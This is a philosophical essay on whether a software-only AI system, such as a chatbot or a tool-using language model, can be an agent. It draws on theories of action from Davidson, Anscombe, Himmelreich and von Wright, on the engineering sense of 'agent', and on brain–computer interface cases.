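# Whether an AI system that is only software can be an agent

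## What does it mean to ask whether software can act?

In the philosophy of action, an agent is something that can perform actions, and an action is something an agent does rather than something that merely happens to it or in it. Healthy adult humans are the standard example, and they usually act by moving their bodies, as when they walk, lift things, type or speak. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems have no body to move. They are software that takes in text or other data and produces more. Whether such a system can be an agent matters partly because people are held responsible for what they do and usually not for what merely happens in them.

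A chatbot is a language model that developers have set up to converse, and its only output is text for a person to read or hear. When a traveller types that she wants to cancel a hotel booking, the chatbot replies with instructions to open the confirmation e-mail, follow the link and press the red button. She does so, and the booking is cancelled. A tool-using system is a language model whose output can also run programs, send messages or alter records without a person carrying out each step. If she types the same sentence to this system, her reservation disappears from the hotel's database a few seconds later without her pressing anything.

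English uses verbs of action in both cases, saying that the chatbot "told" her how to cancel and that the tool-using system "cancelled". These verbs are weak evidence that either system acted. Wong notes in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) that a sceptic can treat them as a manner of speaking, as when we say that a volcano destroyed a village or that detergent cleaned a stain. The sceptic may be wrong, but we would need evidence other than the verbs to show it.

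### Doing and happening

A person may raise her hand to greet a friend, or her hand may go up because a researcher has sent a magnetic pulse into her brain. The two movements might look the same to a bystander, but only the greeting is something she did. Wong draws the same contrast between kicking and the jerk of the leg that follows a tap on the knee, and between reasoning one's way to the solution of a problem and having the solution come unbidden while one's mind wanders. The reasoning is a mental action, which requires no visible movement. In the classic version of the puzzle, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left of my raising my arm once we set aside the arm's going up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* begins with this question.

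For software, this contrast raises two questions. Wong's "problem of action" is whether a given piece of behaviour was an exercise of the system's agency or something that happened to it, and the "problem of agenthood" is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have mostly worked on the first because they had adult humans in mind, and nobody seriously doubted that adult humans are agents. We can't simply assume that infants, insects and computer programs are agents too.

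The two questions are easy to confuse. Suppose the booking disappears, and the hotel's engineers ask whether the tool-using system cancelled it or a faulty memory chip corrupted the record. The question is sensible and has an answer. But one can also ask whether a washing machine finished its cycle or a short circuit stopped it, without supposing that washing machines act. Wong similarly argues that being able to tell an output of a learning process from one caused by a circuit glitch does not show that the system was active in any substantial sense when it produced the learned output. So where it is in doubt whether a system is an agent, the problem of agenthood has to come first. The two questions cannot be fully separated, since nobody can say whether a thing is able to act without some idea of which of its behaviours would be actions. Wong concedes this, and proposes to examine both the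 inner organisation and the behaviour of artificial systems.

### The standard account of intentional action

Most philosophers have approached action through intentional action, which is action done for a reason or in pursuit of a goal the agent has. Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) is about the role of causes in explaining what people do, and its opening essay, first published in 1963, shaped much of the later debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates that essay's argument with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. Larry's desire for a haircut and his belief that Gus will provide one together make sense of the trip. The contested claim was that they also cause it. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it, and that pair would make just as much sense of the trip. If he nevertheless went for the haircut,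 the obvious difference is that the first desire and belief caused him to go and the second pair did not.

The same event can fall under several descriptions. A person who flips a switch also turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. On this account she performed one action, which was intentional under the first two descriptions and unintentional under the third. If every action must be intentional under some description, a system that cannot act intentionally cannot do anything by accident either. Its mistakes would be malfunctions rather than things it did.

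In Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Suppose a man is moving his arms up and down. Asked why, he might say that he is working a pump to send poisoned water to a house, and that he means to kill the people inside. If he is asked why he is poisoning them and replies that he was not aware he was doing that, then his action is not intentional under that description. Anscombe's test depends on the agent's own understanding of what he is doing, whereas Davidson looked to the causes of the behaviour. Both explain action in terms of intentional action and tie intentional action closely to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls these two claims the "standard conception" and the causal theory built on them the "standard theory".

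The standard theory has a well-known problem. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the very movement they gave him a reason to make, but loosening his grip was not something he did. The mental states must therefore cause the movement "in the right way", and philosophers still disagree about what the right way is. Davidson conceded that his essay "Agency" (1971) left the central request for an analysis of agency unanswered. The theory therefore offers no finished definition against which to check software, though beliefs, desires and reasons remain the usual things to look for.

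### The engineering definition

Computer scientists use "agent" in a much less demanding sense. The field's classic textbook is Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* counts as an agent anything we can regard as taking in its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, the parts that produce effects. A human has eyes and ears as sensors, and hands, legs and a vocal tract as actuators. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by displaying things on a screen, writing files and sending packets. By this definition, the chatbot in the traveller's booking example acts when it displays words on her screen, and the tool-using system acts when it sends the command to the hotel.

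The running example in *Intelligent Agents* is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It detects which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, and it can suck, move left, move right or do nothing. A table that pairs every possible history of inputs with an output completely describes its behaviour, without mentioning beliefs or desires. A program whose whole environment consists of keyboard input and characters on a screen also qualifies as an agent. *Intelligent Agents* dismisses the worry that such an environment is not real, on the grounds that what matters is how complex the relation is between behaviour, inputs and the measure of success.

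In the engineering sense, an agent is any system that takes inputs from an environment and produces outputs that affect it. Almost any working program meets this definition. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that one could treat even a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", but they say this would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the notion as a "tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and everything else.

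Arguments about whether software can act go wrong when they switch between the engineering and philosophical senses of "agent". For example, someone might argue that a tool-using system is an agent, that agents have reasons for what they do and must answer for it, and that the system therefore has reasons and must answer for what it does. The first premise is true in the engineering sense and the second is at best true in the philosophical sense, so the conclusion doesn't follow. A critic makes the reverse mistake by objecting that a company's "AI agent" cannot be an agent because it wants nothing, when the company's engineers never said that it did. "Rational" and "autonomy" also have technical senses that have little to do with weighing reasons or governing one's own life. In *Intelligent Agents*, a rational system selects whichever output has the highest expected score on a performance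 measure, typically one that a designer devised, and autonomy means relying on one's own inputs instead of the designer's prior knowledge.

Wong complains that the 2020 edition of the textbook begins from an "entirely undefended premise" that artificial systems are agents. This seems a little harsh as a criticism of the definition, given the remark about the calculator, but it is a fair description of how readers have used the word. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) find that philosophers often assume without argument that language models are agents, as do the companies that now sell products called agents.

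### Kinds of agency

Many cases lie between the calculator and Anscombe's poisoner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that agency in the loosest sense is nearly everywhere, because things bring about changes in each other whenever they stand in causal relations. Fire acts on a log in that sense. A more interesting notion of agency begins with ants that build a nest or a cat that stalks a bird, since they do something the fire does not.

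Minimal agency is goal-directed behaviour that a system itself controls, without reflection or moral understanding. The term comes from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran and colleagues, who held that even bacteria qualify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their version also requires that the system maintain itself through metabolism, which excludes software. Without that requirement, whether software qualifies remains an open question. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, instead treat agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment and oneself, pursuing goals, forming expectations about the value of different behaviours, deciding, planning and monitoring, learning from error, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of these capacities, but a sponge larva swims toward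 light and finds a place on the reef to anchor, and a robotic vacuum cleaner learns the map of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either the larva or the vacuum cleaner some claim to agency, provided one keeps in mind how limited its capacities are.

Intentional agency also requires that the system act for reasons or in pursuit of goals that it has. Moral agency further requires that others can rightly hold the system responsible, and so praise or blame it, for what it does. A cat stalking a bird plausibly has a goal, but people don't consider it morally guilty if it catches the bird.

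Whether something is owed moral consideration is a separate question from whether it can act or be blamed. A newborn is owed care long before anyone could blame her for something. Many philosophers connect that claim to care with the capacity to feel. Chai and Railton think there is little reason to believe that existing AI systems have felt experience, though they admit that it is poorly understood. So even a firm conclusion that the tool-using system cancelled the booking, in the full sense in which a clerk would have, would not settle whether the system is to blame for cancelling the wrong one or whether switching it off wrongs it.

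### How chatbots and tool-using systems work

A language model is a trained network that takes a text and produces likely continuations piece by piece. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the steps using GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI. They judge that the basic architecture has stayed the same in later models, though these are larger and handle images and sound. A program splits the input into tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. It converts each token into a list of 12,288 numbers that places it near tokens with similar uses, then adjusts the list to record the token's position in the text. The lists pass through 96 processing blocks in sequence. In each block, an operation called attention computes how strongly the tokens bear on one another, and a second network transforms the result. The final output is a probability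 for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one of the most likely tokens by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches its maximum length.

The model itself retains nothing between conversations, and within a conversation the growing text serves as its memory. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes he has left himself.

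At the start of training, the network's internal numbers, 175 billion of them in GPT-3, are random. Engineers feed in the beginning of a passage, say "Elephants don't play", and compare the resulting probabilities with the word that actually followed, "chess". Early on, the most probable word may be "purple". An algorithm works out how each internal number contributed to the error and shifts them all slightly to reduce it. Engineers repeat this over the training text, which for GPT-3 came to about 300 billion tokens. The result can continue almost any text but is not yet much of an assistant. Engineers next train it on examples of tasks done well, such as articles paired with their summaries. In the reinforcement learning that follows, people rate the model's answers, and further adjustments make the kinds of answer they liked more probable. For mathematics and programming, developers also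 use other models to score single steps in a chain of reasoning or to rank whole chains. Reinforcement learning therefore fits the model to a score for what it produces rather than to text that people have already written, a difference that matters to the question of whether such a system has goals.

Developers give a model tools by describing operations it can request, such as "look up booking" and "cancel booking", and the format for requesting them. When the model generates a line in that format, an ordinary program reads it, sends the command to the hotel and adds the hotel's reply to the model's input, and the model continues from there. Developers usually combine this with stored notes that serve as a longer memory, prompts that make the model write out a plan before it starts, and rounds in which it checks its own work. Chai and Railton describe a system that, when asked for a cinema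 ticket, looks up showtimes and reviews, considers what the user liked before, and buys the ticket, without needing a prompt for each step. They contrast it with early chatbots that only reacted to prompts.

In both versions of the booking story, though, the model itself only produces a string of tokens. The chatbot's string goes to a traveller, who can notice that the advice is wrong and ignore it, while the tool-using system's string goes to a program that executes it. Barandiaran and Almendros stress the importance of this human check. Without it, errors accumulate, and a cake recipe that is 98 per cent right can still end with eggshells, salt and flour in the refrigerator.

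### What "only software" means

*Intelligent Agents* distinguishes the abstract rule that maps inputs to outputs from the program that implements it, and the program always runs in some physical system. When the booking disappears, transistors switch in a data centre, signals travel along cables, and a storage device somewhere changes its state. These are physical events, just as an arm rising is, but the system has no limb to move. Bodily movement, in the sense at issue, is a visible change in the position of an agent's body or its parts, so a change inside a chip does not count, and neither does a change inside a brain.

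Chai and Railton sort current systems by how they interact with the world. Digital systems, such as programs that write code or operate a web browser, only take in and output data. Embodied systems, such as robots and self-driving cars, sense their surroundings and move through them. Systems like smart glasses fall in between, because they detect what is in front of the wearer and offer guidance while the wearer does the physical work. "Only software" covers the digital systems. It also covers the glasses with respect to their output, since they don't move anything.

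Whether a system is only software depends on what its language model is connected to, not on the kind of model. Developers could connect the same model to a booking system or to a mechanical arm. Someone who thinks that acting requires some sort of body would have to say that the system with the arm might be an agent, but the one with the booking system could not be. The Embodiment View, which holds that agents must act by moving their own biological bodies, rules out both.

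## Does acting require moving a body?

Davidson gave the best-known argument that acting requires moving a body. In "Agency" he held that people ultimately do everything by moving their bodies. He wrote, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." If that is literally true, software without a body cannot do anything.

### Tracing deeds back to the body

A hotel clerk cancels a booking by sending a command, sends the command by pressing a key, and presses the key by moving her finger. She doesn't move her finger by doing something else, so the series stops there. Davidson called such an action "primitive". The series has to stop somewhere, because nobody could ever begin if each thing had to be done by first doing another. For ordinary actions, it seems to stop at a movement of the body. People shut doors, sign contracts and insult colleagues by moving their hands or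 mouths.

For Davidson, cancelling the booking is one action under several descriptions, like flipping the switch that alerts the burglar. In his example, a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, nothing remains for her to do, so Davidson concludes that the killing is the same event as the movement, described by one of its effects, rather than a second action that the movement caused. A slightly odd consequence is that the killing is over before the king is dead. Joel Feinberg and Arthur Danto instead treated opening a door as a separate action caused by the movement of one's arm. Fink (2011), in *Are all Actions Movements of the Agent's Body?*, objects that the arm's movement is already enough to open the door, so an extra action in between would contribute nothing.

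This way of tracing deeds back also separates people from their tools. We can describe what a person did in terms of more and more distant effects, which Feinberg called the accordion effect. If Jones swings a bat and hits a ball that breaks a window, then Jones broke the window. We don't say that the bat broke it, although its movement was also a cause. If a naval officer presses a button to call for tea, but it fires a torpedo that sinks a ship, then he sank the ship. If a wave had thrown him against the button, he would not have sunk the ship, because he would not have been intentionally doing something with his body.

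The tool-using system that cancels the traveller's booking has no equivalent of the clerk's finger. Someone who follows Davidson strictly can say that the system is like the bat, which was a cause of the breakage but not an agent.

One objection to tracing the clerk's action back only as far as her finger is that neurons fire and muscles contract before it moves, so perhaps she did something else first. Davidson answered that making those events happen is moving her finger, under another description. A person who raises her arm intends to do whatever it takes to make the arm go up, even if she has never heard of neurons. James Montmarquet and other critics replied that this undermines the thesis. If raising her arm is causing it to rise, then raising it cannot be the same event as its rising, since nothing causes itself. The action would have to be something inside her, and the visible movement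 would be its effect.

Fink defends Davidson by separating two senses of "move", which the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby had marked with subscripts. The verb takes an object in "I moved my finger" but not in "my finger moved". Fink holds that all actions are movements in the first sense, where someone moves something, and that Davidson never meant to identify an action with the finger's going up. This removes the contradiction, but it weakens the thesis as a reason for requiring a body. On Fink's reading, to move my finger is to bring about internal events that make the finger move, and it is then hard to see why the first effect outside the brain has to occur in a finger. *Are actions bodily movements?* (2021) defends the bodily view but acknowledges in its summary that the view "now commands fewer adherents".

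### Thinking and leaving things undone

Mental actions, such as adding two numbers in one's head, deciding to leave a job or imagining a tree, don't involve bodily movement in the ordinary sense. Davidson knew this, and he made his claim only on a "generous" reading of bodily movement that covers standing fast and mental acts such as deciding and computing.

Standing fast is easy to count as a bodily movement, since a soldier who holds his place in a pushing crowd is using his muscles to control where his body is. Deciding is harder to count, because only the brain need change. Davidson set such cases aside on the grounds that his main argument, about how actions relate to their effects, did not depend on them. That was reasonable for his purposes, but such a broad sense of "movement" matters a great deal for software. If a change in a brain can be the "movement" in which an action consists,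 then software cannot be ruled out as an agent merely because it makes no visible movement. One would need some other reason to count changes in brains but not changes in chips.

A person can perform a mental action by adding numbers in their head, but few people think a pocket calculator does so when it adds. There may well be a reason to treat the two differently, but since neither visibly moves, it would have to concern something the person has and the calculator lacks, such as understanding or intention. Humans and other animals acquire bodily agency before they can reason, but Wong sees no a priori reason why an artificial system would have to. This leaves it possible for a system to have mental agency without bodily agency, though it doesn't show that any system does.

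Himmelreich's *Agency and Embodiment* adds omissions to the cases against the general claim. A person can skip a meeting or refuse to help a friend without moving, and others may rightly blame her for it. Omissions seem to me weaker evidence than mental arithmetic, because one can deny that they are actions. Perhaps the person who skipped the meeting is to blame for an action she failed to perform. Mental arithmetic would still need a different explanation.

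A defender of the bodily view can concede both kinds of case and still hold that all other actions require moving a body. Philosophers call things like pouring milk or shutting a door "overt actions", and these seem to involve the body essentially. If overt actions require bodily movement, software might at most think, and could never cancel a booking. Himmelreich's main argument is that even overt actions don't require bodily movement.

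### Jim and the ball machine

Himmelreich divides the Embodiment View into three assumptions:

- The agent of an action must perform it herself.
- She performs it only if her body moves.
- Her body is her biological body, and not any other object that does a body's work.

He claims that philosophers have written in ways that invite this view, though he doesn't accuse Davidson of holding all of it. Helen Steward invites it, for example, by holding that only creatures of biological origin move themselves. Others, he says, have built arguments on it. He opposes the view with two claims about agency that he expects rival theories to share: every action has at least one agent, and every agent has mental states of some kind, such as beliefs, desires or intentions.

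The argument turns on a pair of cases. Twin Jim wants to break the window of an old garden shed, so he picks up a stone and throws it, and the window breaks. He meets all the conditions of the Embodiment View. Jim also wants to break a shed window, but he has a ball-shooting machine that he controls through a brain–computer interface, a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands. Jim keeps still, the machine fires, and the window breaks. Himmelreich then reasons as follows:

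1. Breaking the window is an action in Jim's case, because it is one in Twin Jim's case and only the tool has changed.
2. Every action has an agent.
3. The only candidates are Jim and the machine.
4. The machine is not an agent, because it has no mental states.
5. So Jim is the agent.
6. But Jim's biological body did not move, so by the Embodiment View he is not the agent.

Jim cannot both be and not be the agent, so something has to go, and Himmelreich gives up the Embodiment View.

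Himmelreich considers several ways to deny that Jim acted without moving his body. The first is that Jim only loaded the machine, and the broken window was a consequence of this rather than a further action. Himmelreich finds no argument for treating the breaking as an action when Twin Jim does it but as a mere consequence when Jim does. He also rejects the suggestion that Jim and the machine broke the window together, because participants in a joint action need mental states and the machine has none. A third objection is that Jim's body moved when he put the machine in position and filled it. Himmelreich replies that Jim could have done all that and then decided to leave the window alone. Preparing to break a window and breaking it are separate actions, and Jim's body was still during the breaking. His brain changed at that moment, but that does not count as a bodily movement.

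The most doubtful step is the claim that only the tool has changed. That is true when a brick replaces a stone, but Jim's machine also replaces his arm, and whether anything can replace the arm is the point in dispute. The appeal to symmetry therefore gives little support to the claim that Jim broke the window unless one already accepts it. I think most people will. If the owner of the shed asks who did it, "Jim" is a true answer, and it would be ridiculous to say that nobody did because Jim was sitting still. *When Thinking is Doing*, an article on responsibility for what people do through such interfaces, similarly recommends that courts generally treat these acts as ordinary actions and that the law broaden its definition of action as "willed bodily movement".

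Himmelreich refutes the strict view that acting requires a visible bodily movement, but not Davidson's own position that every action goes back to something the agent simply does. Jim presumably did something mental at the moment of firing. On the generous reading, this can be his primitive action, and "he broke the window" describes it by its effect, just as "she killed the king" describes what the queen did with her hand.

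### Acting through other bodies

Himmelreich drops the assumptions of the Embodiment View one at a time, and each time a different kind of disembodied action becomes possible.

| Kind | Assumption dropped | Who performs the action | Whose body moves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy action | The agent performs the action herself | Someone else | The other person's | A spokesperson delivers the president's statement |
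| Extended action | The agent's body moves | The agent | Another individual's or a tool's | A pilot steers a drone through a brain–computer interface |
| Extended movement | The body is the biological body | The agent | The agent's own, in a wide sense of "body" | A person moves a prosthetic arm through a brain–computer interface |

Jim's shot is an extended action if we say that the machine moved and his body did not. If the machine were part of his body, the shot would be an extended movement. Himmelreich finds it implausible that a ball machine is part of Jim's body, because it lacks the right connection to him, but he mentions the view that a person's body is whatever she controls. It is more natural to count a permanently attached arm as part of the body if the wearer can move it without thinking about it. Himmelreich also imagines Jake, a paraplegic man who logs into an artificial humanoid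 body, perceives the world from inside it and loses all awareness of his biological body. It makes some sense to say that Jake has two bodies.

Defining a body as whatever an agent controls does not help to show that software acts. Software could have a body under this definition, and the tool-using system's body might include the hotel's database. But to say this, we would first have to know that the system was an agent and that it controlled the database in the relevant way.

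Himmelreich also considers a drone pilot who programs the aircraft in advance to fly a patrol pattern or to react to unexpected activity on the ground. He suggests that we may see the drone's movements as the pilot's actions. I find this less clear than Jim's case. Jim determines when the machine fires, whereas the pilot may not know that anything has happened on the ground, let alone that the drone is responding to it. The more the equipment determines without her, the stranger it becomes to describe its movements as something she is doing at the time.

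Proxy actions bear on an older dispute over whether groups can act. A company or a government has no body, so a person has to sign its contracts or read out its verdicts. Kirk Ludwig used Davidson's thesis in an argument against group agency, and Raimo Tuomela denied that a collective is a self-sufficient agent, because it cannot perform basic bodily actions. Himmelreich answers that an agent doesn't always have to perform her own actions. When a mafia commander forces a subordinate to steal a ring, the commander is an agent of the theft and answerable for it, even though he never touches the ring. A group's actions could be proxy actions too. Stoutland (2008) goes further and concludes that social groups are genuine agents, since actions do not consist of bodily movements. Himmelreich claims only that lacking a body does not prevent a group from being an agent, and he leaves open whether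 a group has the mind it would also need.

Groups are the closest familiar example of an agent without a body, but they are an imperfect model for software. A company acts through employees, who have bodies and minds and usually know whom they are acting for. The tool-using system cancels the booking without any such person. The chatbot does need a person to press the red button, but the traveller is cancelling her own reservation for her own reasons, so she is not the chatbot's proxy, just as a driver who follows a road sign is not the sign's proxy.

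### Speaking and typing through an implant

Himmelreich's Jim is imaginary, but people with paralysis now do the same general kind of thing every day. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. He is paralysed and can no longer speak clearly. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to speak, a decoder estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model assembles the sounds into words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own can read them aloud.

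He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present, and kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives about 36 words a minute for typing on a phone and 160 for natural conversation. He rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct, counting those he had corrected himself, and 53 per cent came out exactly right at the first attempt. Card and colleagues also tested accuracy by asking him to repeat sentences from a screen. The decoder got more than 99 per cent of the words right when he used his voice, at about 31 words a minute, and 96.5 per cent when he spoke silently, at about 50 words a minute.

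In silent speech, he moved the muscles of his face without making a sound, and he came to prefer it because it was less tiring. He also selects buttons on the screen by looking at them. His body is not as still as Jim's, so he is not a clear example of action without movement. A defender of the Embodiment View could say that he talks by moving his face, though this doesn't quite fit how the device works, since the electrodes record activity in his brain and not the movement of his lips.

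A man known as T18 can type, although his spinal cord is injured and he cannot move his fingers. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes how a decoder distinguished 30 finger movements, three for each finger, and turned them into the keys of an ordinary keyboard. Over the sessions, his speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, or about 22 words. The decoder's design did not change and its accuracy stayed about the same, although the researchers recalibrated it daily and had more and more data to train it on. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from his practice. This is some further reason to call his typing an action, since people get better with practice at things they do. In another trial, a person with tetraplegia used decoded finger movements to steer a virtual quadcopter through courses of rings. Each trial had a single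 participant, so the speeds may not carry over to other patients, but one person who types without moving is enough to refute the claim that acting requires moving a body.

These cases don't give us much reason to think that action requires a body that the agent can at least try to move. This weaker requirement does fit all of them, and it would exclude software. To type a letter, T18 tries to move a particular finger, as he could before his injury, and the electrodes record from an area of the brain involved in planning movement. But suppose that these decoders, which read attempted movements, were replaced by one that could tell directly which letter T18 wanted to type, so that he no longer had to think about his fingers. It would be strange to say that he typed with the old device but not with the new one.

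### Action as trying

T18 fails to move his finger but succeeds in typing a letter, and his contribution to both outcomes is the attempt. Some philosophers have concluded that the agent's contribution to any action is the attempt. William James reported a case in 1890 that shows why. A patient who had lost the feeling in his arm closed his eyes and tried to raise it while someone held it down. When he opened his eyes, he was astonished to find that the arm had not moved. He had certainly tried, and he had noticed no difference from the times when he succeeded. It is natural to infer that the same kind of trying takes place when the arm does go up.

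Brian O'Shaughnessy argued that a healthy person who lifts a cup is trying to lift it, though we seldom say so because "trying" suggests difficulty. An onlooker who suspects that the cup is glued to the table can truly say that the person is trying to lift it, and her suspicion makes no difference to what the person is doing. In *Actions* (1980) Hornsby went further and identified every action with an event of trying, which happens inside the body and causes the muscles to contract and the limb to move. On this view, the limb's movement is a result of the action and not part of it.

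In *Action and Trying*, McGinn uses paralysis to challenge Davidson's remark that we never do more than move our bodies and the rest is up to nature. A physiotherapist asks a patient to try to move her arm, and she finds that she can't. She will think that she is trying and that nature is preventing the movement. Her arm is as much a part of nature as a weight too heavy for her to lift, so it may be more accurate to say that we never do more than try.

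Himmelreich grants that his argument doesn't apply to theories that identify actions with tryings, because they never included the Embodiment View. Their defenders can say that Jim tried to break the window and that his trying made the machine fire. But these theories have the awkward consequence that nobody has ever directly seen another person act, since the rising arms and breaking windows we see are only effects. People who find this incredible will prefer to say that an action includes at least some of what follows from the trying.

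On this theory, software does not need limbs to try to do something, but it does need to be capable of mental events, because Hornsby and O'Shaughnessy understand trying as a mental event. Someone who tries to raise her arm has an aim, and she can be surprised to learn that she has not achieved it. A phone that displays "trying to connect" is sending a signal at intervals until it receives an answer, and we don't take this as evidence that phones act. Whether a language model's repeated attempts at a task are any different depends on whether it has aims of its own.

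### A still body and a missing mind

Jim has a body that happens to be still. He grew up reaching for things and throwing them, and he could pick up a stone tomorrow. The participants in the implant trials are partly similar, since they moved freely before they became ill or injured. The fact that an agent can perform one action without moving does not show that something without a body could perform any. Similarly, an English speaker may be silent all day, but this doesn't show that something could be an English speaker without ever having been able to say a word.

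In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson (1995) invented a case that goes further than Jim's: the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground of their planet. They have sensations, thoughts, beliefs and desires, and they care a great deal about the local weather. But they cannot behave in any way, and are not even disposed to, because they lack the physical equipment. Strawson used them against philosophers who think that any account of the mind must refer to behaviour. His opponents can ask what makes it true that a Watcher hopes for rain rather than fears it, if it would never do anything about either. One reply is that the Watcher would be pleased if rain came and disappointed if it didn't.

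If the Weather Watchers are possible, there could be agents that have never moved and never will. A Watcher who wonders whether red skies bring rain, and counts up the occasions it remembers, seems to perform a mental action. Strawson himself has since argued that very little of our thinking is action. We can set our minds to a problem, but after that the thoughts either come or they don't. Even on this view, a Watcher could still act by setting its mind to the question about red skies. But the case does not by itself show that software could be an agent, since the Watchers still have bodies, rooted in the soil. They also perform no overt actions, such as breaking a window, because nothing they decide has any effect outside them.

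Jim's decision does have such an effect, because a cable runs from his brain to a machine. So to change the world, an agent needs a mind and some route from that mind to the world, but the route need not be an arm. The tool-using system has a route, since its output reaches the hotel's database, but it may lack a mind.

Himmelreich excludes the ball machine, both as an agent and as Jim's partner, only because it has no mental states. Suppose that Jim instead tells an AI system to get rid of the window, and the system chooses the angle, the force and the moment. If the system has mental states, it might be the agent, either alone or together with Jim, so we can no longer conclude that Jim is. If it has none, it is part of Jim's equipment, however sophisticated it is, and by the same reasoning the traveller cancelled her booking herself, using the system to do it. Himmelreich says that group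 agency requires a mind even if it does not require embodiment, and this applies to software as well. But he deliberately leaves open what it is to believe, desire or intend something, so his argument does not tell us what a program would have to be like to be an agent.

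## If movement is not required, what makes something an action?

On the change-based account, to act is to bring about or prevent a change, whether or not a body moves. Suppose an office manager asks a tool-using system to make room on a full disk, and the system deletes a file of old invoices that would otherwise have remained. The deletion therefore looks like a good case of software acting.

### What would have happened anyway

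The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave an early version of this account in *Norm and Action* (1963), a book about the logic of duties and permissions. Its third chapter, *Act and Ability*, describes acting as interfering with the course of nature. An event is a change from one state of affairs to another, such as a window going from closed to open. To act is to bring about a change that would not have happened by itself, and this requires an agent. If a spring pulls a door open as soon as it shuts, nobody can open that door, though somebody could close it or hold it closed.

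So there are three states to consider: how things were at the start, how they were at the end, and how they would have been at the end if the agent had not interfered. Von Wright made all three explicit in a later essay on deontic logic and the general theory of action. In the example, the file existed at the start, did not exist at the end, and would still have existed if the system had not interfered.

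Von Wright's notation uses p for a state of affairs, ~p for its absence, T for the passage from one occasion to the next, and d for doing. If p stands for "the file exists", then pT~p means that the file exists and then does not, and d(pT~p) means that an agent makes this happen. Since the file may exist or not on each of the two occasions, there are four possible sequences and four elementary acts.

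| Act | Notation | At the start | Without interference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing | d(~pTp) | No file | Still no file | A program creates the file |
| Destroying | d(pT~p) | File | File remains | A program deletes it |
| Preserving | d(pTp) | File | File disappears | A program rescues it from a nightly clean-up |
| Suppressing, or preventing | d(~pT~p) | No file | File appears | A program blocks its download |

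The next chapter of the book, *The Logic of Action*, points out that these acts exclude one another. An agent can destroy a file only if it would otherwise have remained, and can preserve it only if it would otherwise have disappeared. So we can't tell what anyone did from a record of the disk before and after. If the file was there at noon and is still there at one, a program may have preserved it, or nothing may have happened at all.

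The condition about what would have happened creates a difficulty for software. Von Wright says that a change happens "of itself" when it is due to natural causes and independent of any agent. If a man shoots someone at the very moment the victim dies of a stroke, the shooter has not killed him. But if two men shoot at the same time, and either shot would have been enough, each of them has killed the victim. Suppose the manager sends a command to delete the invoices at the very moment an automatic clean-up removes them. She did not delete the invoices if the clean-up is part of nature, like the stroke, but they both did if the clean-up is an agent, like a second gunman. The definition therefore can't settle whether the program is an agent, because we have to know that before we can apply it.

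Von Wright was writing about human acts and didn't consider software, but nothing in the formulas refers to a body. He says that bodily movements are a prerequisite of most human acts, and he counts corporations, courts and states as "impersonal agents", while leaving open whether their acts are just the acts of people. Lucas (2006), in *Von Wright's Action Revisited*, takes it to be one of von Wright's basic insights that an action belongs to one agent considered in relation to nature. The account therefore needs an agent that can be distinguished from nature, but it doesn't require that agent to have a body.

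### Acting as causing a change

Every act has what von Wright calls a result, which belongs to it by definition. For example, someone has opened a window only if the window is open, at least briefly. An act may also have consequences, which its result causes, such as the room getting colder. The same change can be a consequence of one act and the result of another, since cooling the room is also an act. In the example, the file's absence is the result of deleting it. The extra space is a consequence of the deletion and the result of making room.

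Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, turn this into a general theory. They say an action is "a causing of an event by an agent", and they deny that actions are themselves events. They agree with Montmarquet that raising an arm is not the same event as its rising. But they reject Hornsby's view that the action is an earlier event inside the body, since we don't need special equipment to see people raise their arms.

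They also reject the older idea that agents cause their own actions. If causing an action were itself an action, the agent would have to cause that one too, and so on without end. On their view, an agent causes only the result of the action and some of its consequences. Wittgenstein asked what is left of my raising my arm once we set aside its going up. This view lets Hyman answer, in *Three Fallacies about Action*, that what remains is the fact that I made my arm go up.

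In Davidson's example, a queen kills a king by poisoning him. Hyman says that the killing is, roughly, the causal relation between the queen and the king's death, so we won't find it among the events that led to the death, such as the contraction of a muscle in her arm or the movement of the phial. If he is right, an engineer who traces the electrical signals from the language model to the disk won't find the deletion among them either, but that wouldn't show that the system did nothing.

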